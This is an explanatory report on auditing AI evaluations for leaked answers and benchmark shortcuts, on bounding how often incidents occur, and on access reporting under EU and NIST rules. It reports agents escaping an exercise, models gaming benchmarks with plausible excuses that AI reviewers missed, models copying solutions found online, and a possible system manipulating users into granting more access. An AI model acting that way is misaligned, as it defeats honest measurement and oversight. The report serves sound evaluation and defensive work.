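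An auditor can look for hidden sources of information by asking for something the permitted sources don't contain. She could generate a random eight-digit number, store it only in the marking sheet, and ask Marlow & Pike's assistant for it. The assistant has a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing correctly, so a correct answer almost certainly means it reached the marking sheet or a copy. The test won't reveal other leaks, and a system may search harder for a missing answer than it would in ordinary work. She should run such tests only in a closed environment, because some agents in AISI's exercise went outside the exercise after wrongly concluding that their task was impossible. Anthropic has since added to its pre-release tests a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

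Auditors can also use unsolvable tasks to test transcript reviewers, because every pass on such a task must be a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught 86–89% of the shortcuts on the simpler tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In some of the missed cases, the model's output included a plausible excuse for its changes.

### Automated searches for shortcuts

An auditor can also have an AI agent look for shortcuts before anyone runs the test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool built for this at the University of California, Berkeley. BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then checks for eight types of flaw that the researchers identified from past incidents. Finally, it tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, using only the information and actions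 available to a system taking the test. This last stage tests whether a flaw can be exploited, since suspicious code may turn out to be harmless.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Many of the flaws involved scoring, but one of the eight types was leaving answers where the agent could reach them during the test. This was among the main flaws in MLE-Bench and WebArena. The results prove that the shortcuts existed, but not that models on the leaderboards had used them.

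Wang and colleagues then had another agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original shortcuts stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Up to three rounds of searching and repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A share of zero means that BenchJack, running on Anthropic's Claude Code, could no longer find a working shortcut. BenchJack's list of flaws came from known incidents, so it could miss a new type, and a stronger agent might find shortcuts that BenchJack could not.

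### Estimating what nobody has found

An auditor who finds no cases in n independent runs can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 runs.

This assumes the reviewer catches every case. If the reviewer catches only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s). At 42%, the low end of the detection rates Zhong and colleagues measured, 300 clean runs give a bound of 2.4%. Repeated runs of the same task also count for less than runs of new tasks. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and a leak affects either all ten attempts or none, the auditor has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10%.

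The auditor also has to count only the runs in which an incident could have happened. Dividing 3 by Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would give a very small number that means little, because many of those runs may have had no internet access and so no chance of an incident.

An auditor who has found some shortcuts can use the *Good–Turing estimate* to estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen only once divided by the total number of uses recorded. If reviewers have recorded 40 uses of shortcuts, and 6 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 6/40 = 15%. The reasoning is that if each of the 40 uses in turn had come last, exactly 6 would have been of a new kind, because their kinds don't appear among the other 39.

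With only 40 uses, the estimate could easily be off by 10 percentage points. It also depends on how reviewers define a kind of shortcut. If they treat every website as a separate kind, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate will be misleadingly low if reviewers recognise only familiar shortcuts, because they won't record new ones. The 15% also doesn't measure how harmful a new kind would be.

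Both calculations assume that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. A new model may be able to use a source that earlier models couldn't. In CAISI's Cybench logs, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding solutions online. An auditor with logs from only the other models would have found none of these successes, and her bound would not have applied to GPT-5. A new tool, document or network setting can also create a shortcut that was impossible in every recorded run. The auditor can still check the new setup for known shortcuts, but she needs new runs to recalculate the 3/n bound and the 15%.

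## What should an evaluation report about access, and when should it be repeated?

An evaluation report should list what the system could access, what the evaluator told it, and what budget it had, because readers can't interpret or reproduce the score without these facts. Evaluators should repeat the evaluation when a condition its conclusion depends on no longer holds.

### Two scores on the same benchmark

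CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so scores with the same label came from different tests. Suppose one evaluator reports 76% for model A with internet access, and another reports 72% for model B without it. The gap is 20 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A may be better at programming, but it may also have downloaded a package that B needed and couldn't get, or copied some published fixes.

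In CAISI's case, leaks probably made little difference, but it could work this out only because it had kept the transcripts.

CAISI proposes that benchmark developers document which affordances a model should have, including internet access, and which rules the prompt should state. If this specification is public, other researchers can suggest changes when they find a loophole. But one specification can't suit every claim. An evaluator who wants to know the most a misuser could achieve may need access that the specification rules out, and should then report how the test differed. Revising a specification also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. NAAIMES recommends version numbers in which the first digit changes when the design changes significantly, and removing internet access is surely a significant change.

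CAISI also encourages evaluators to share transcripts. The SWE-bench repository hosts logs from leaderboard submissions, so when people learned that agents could read later fixes in the code history, they could use the logs to assess the effect on the leaderboard. Evaluators who want to keep some tasks private can share transcripts from a representative subset. If they can't share any, they can still publish their settings and explain how they checked for cheating.

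Two evaluators can give a model the same tools and still test different systems. NAAIMES warns that companies serving the same model may offer different context lengths or store its weights less precisely, which can affect what the model does. It therefore advises evaluators to record the provider, the model version, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should also keep full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers.

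### What the EU Code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed current rules. It sets two minimum standards for elicitation. First, developers must get as much out of the model as relevant misusers could, which calls for testing near the limit of its capabilities. Second, they must match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example by providing equivalent tools and scaffolding.

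Before releasing a model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how scores varied between settings. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check reliably for leaks. If a model used a leaked answer in 1% of runs, five random runs would include such a case only about 5% of the time.

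The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. Other grounds for an update include material changes in the model's affordances, such as access to additional tools, and in how people use it or build it into other systems. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed.

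The Code binds only companies that sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways. The Commission's power to enforce these parts of the Act was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

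The safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models and doesn't cover AI systems as such. If Marlow & Pike connects a model to its payroll, the chapter places no duty on the company. The model's developer has to consider foreseeable integrations, but it may never learn about this one. The Code also leaves "material" undefined, so a developer has to judge whether a new tool counts as material. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, because the developer only has to publish a summary of its report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

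### NIST's draft and developers' own frameworks

AI 800-2, the American guidance, is voluntary. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released it as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July. CAISI has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary guidelines and standards among the center's tasks.

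The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and it covers budgets and settings as well as internet access. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output, which prevents one system from beating another simply by using more computation. The draft also stresses documenting settings such as reasoning effort. NAAIMES builds on the draft but does not cover tests of agents, and it refers readers to AI 800-2 and METR for advice on scaffolds and sandboxes.

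Some commenters wanted the draft to go further. Researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that insurers and certifiers increasingly rely on evaluation results, and asked for guidance that considers non-technical readers. An insurer, for example, is unlikely to work out from a settings file that an assistant could read email.

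Developers also write their own safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's, as Stix and colleagues describe it, includes a commitment to assess capabilities that could help a system undermine human control. This commitment is voluntary and comes from one company. A commitment to assess a capability also doesn't necessarily specify which tools the system should have during the assessment, and those tools may affect the result.

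The Code fills part of this gap for companies that sign it, including Google. Their frameworks must describe and justify the points at which they will run additional, lighter tests, and companies may define these points by affordances as well as by time or computing power. A company could commit to a lighter test whenever a model gains a new kind of tool, but it could also choose points based only on training.

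Developers' published reports give some idea of how they test in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' testing with the Code's standard for elicitation. According to the paper, Anthropic reported adapting the computing budget for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example by using flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests.

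### Auditing changes in access

Sharkey and colleagues proposed in 2023 that any decision to expand a system's affordances should be subject to an audit. They argue that release, which regulators often focus on, matters because it gives the system new affordances. But a system that trains while connected to the internet may have dangerous affordances before release, and a released system may gain more with each update.

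Under one proposal, developers would release a system in stages, first to trusted researchers and eventually to the public, with an audit before each stage. More capable systems and those with more affordances would need more thorough audits. Changing the system prompt could also justify a new audit. For example, a model might be unable to carry out a cyberattack until someone adds the manual for an attack tool to that prompt.

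Stix and colleagues add two things to check. The first is the system's *permissions*, such as whether Marlow & Pike's assistant may edit the ledger or only read it. Permissions can change without any new connection. The second is the *deployment context*, meaning the system's job and setting. An assistant that moves from a stationery shop to a power station may need a new review even if its tools stay the same. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access, which would leave an auditor no deliberate decision to review.

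### Do products change too often to audit?

A serious practical objection is that products gain new connections too often for auditors to keep up. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of the severe risks it covers. If a product gained one connector a week and each required a 20-day evaluation, a year's connectors would take 52 × 20 = 1,040 working days to evaluate, enough to occupy more than four teams full time. Testing connectors one at a time would also miss what they make possible together, and each customer may choose a different set.

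How much testing a change needs can depend on the kind of change. Adding 50 contracts to a folder of 1,200 might need only a spot check. A new website that the assistant can read but not write to might need an access check and a short test. A full audit makes sense when the assistant gains private information, a way to send messages or money, or a much larger group of users. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues wanted audits to be proportionate, and the Code separates lighter tests from full assessments.

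Sorting changes by kind has two weaknesses. The first is that small changes can add up. An assistant might gain ten minor sources over a year without any of them triggering an audit. Auditors can reduce this problem by comparing each new version with the last one they fully tested, instead of last week's version. The second weakness is that access can change without anyone at the firm deciding to change it. The company that runs a connector might add a feature overnight, or a colleague might save the payroll file in a shared folder. A regular full test would catch some of these changes, and the Code's six-month limit is a reasonable starting point for powerful models.

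With these two additions, the reply largely answers the objection. The firm still has to classify each change correctly, and the people who want to release a new feature have an incentive to call it minor, so someone outside the product team should classify it.

### An access statement for Marlow & Pike

An *access statement* puts the facts about access on one page, where a buyer or another evaluator can find them. Suppose an evaluator tested Marlow & Pike's assistant in November 2026 with 200 questions about suppliers and 300 different attempts to find out what a colleague earns.

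| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary use, the assistant answers about 88% of clerks' questions about suppliers correctly (176 of 200). Clerks can't learn a colleague's pay from it (0 successes in 300 attempts). |
| Sources | 1,200 supplier contracts; this month's ledger, with total pay by department; a copy of suppliers' websites saved on November 1 |
| Restrictions | Read-only access; no email, payroll file or live internet; no memory between conversations |
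| What the system was told | An accurate list of its sources and restrictions, and an instruction not to discuss pay |
| Budget | 10 searches and 200,000 tokens per question; one attempt |
| Checks made | From the assistant's account, the evaluator opened every permitted source and failed to open the forbidden ones. She searched the sources for the marking sheet. An AI reviewer read all 500 transcripts, and she read 50. |
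| Known gaps | The assistant never had an individual's salary, so the test doesn't show whether it would keep one secret. The folder contained no outdated contracts. |

She would attach the model version, provider, scaffold and full prompt, which another evaluator would need to repeat the test.

Chance alone could move the 88% by about 4.5 points either way. If the 300 attempts were independent and the reviewer missed nothing, the true rate of disclosure in this setup is probably below 1%. Listing the known gaps is as important as reporting these figures, because otherwise a reader might take the 300 failed attempts as evidence that the assistant withholds salaries, when it had none to reveal.

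### Which changes would undo the result?

The two parts of the claim depend on different conditions, so a change can undo one and leave the other mostly intact.

| Later change | 88% of answers correct | Clerks can't learn a colleague's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 more contracts of the same kind | Probably still holds; spot check | Still holds, if the contracts don't mention staff pay |
| Connector to staff email | Uncertain; rerun a sample | No longer supported |
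| Memory between conversations | Uncertain; rerun a sample | No longer supported |
| Stronger model | Needs a new score | No longer supported |
| Someone publishes the test answers | Still holds for the November system | Unaffected |

The email connector invalidates the second part of the claim because a mailbox may contain a letter about someone's pay. The assistant might still refuse to reveal that pay, but the evaluator never tested this. She would have to plant invented salaries in a test mailbox and repeat the 300 attempts to find out.

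Longer memory is easier to overlook, because it adds no source or permission. Suppose the ledger shows total pay for the warehouse office of £15,600 in November and £18,300 in December, after one new clerk joined. If nobody else's pay changed, the new clerk earns £2,700 a month. In the evaluator's test, the ledger showed only the current month and every conversation started fresh, so the assistant never had both totals. An assistant that remembers November's total can subtract it from December's. A firm that reviewed only new connectors would miss this risk.

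A stronger model would probably answer more of the supplier questions correctly, but the firm needs to run them again to find out. The salary result is no longer reliable either, even though the sources are the same, because the new model may be better at estimating pay from overtime entries and job titles. It may also find a way to open the payroll file that the old model missed. The evaluator can reuse her sources and questions, so this retest should take much less work than the original.

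Suppose the firm posts the 200 questions and the marking sheet online in January. The November score is still valid, because the assistant couldn't have had access to them. But the firm can no longer use those questions to test an assistant with live web search, or a model trained after January, without risking a leak. The evaluator would have to write new questions and give them to both the old assistant and the new one, since the new set might be easier. If she instead discovered that the saved copy of the suppliers' websites already contained some of the answers in a form she hadn't searched for, she would have to decide whether finding them there was part of the clerk's job or a leak. If it was a leak, she would have to correct the November score.
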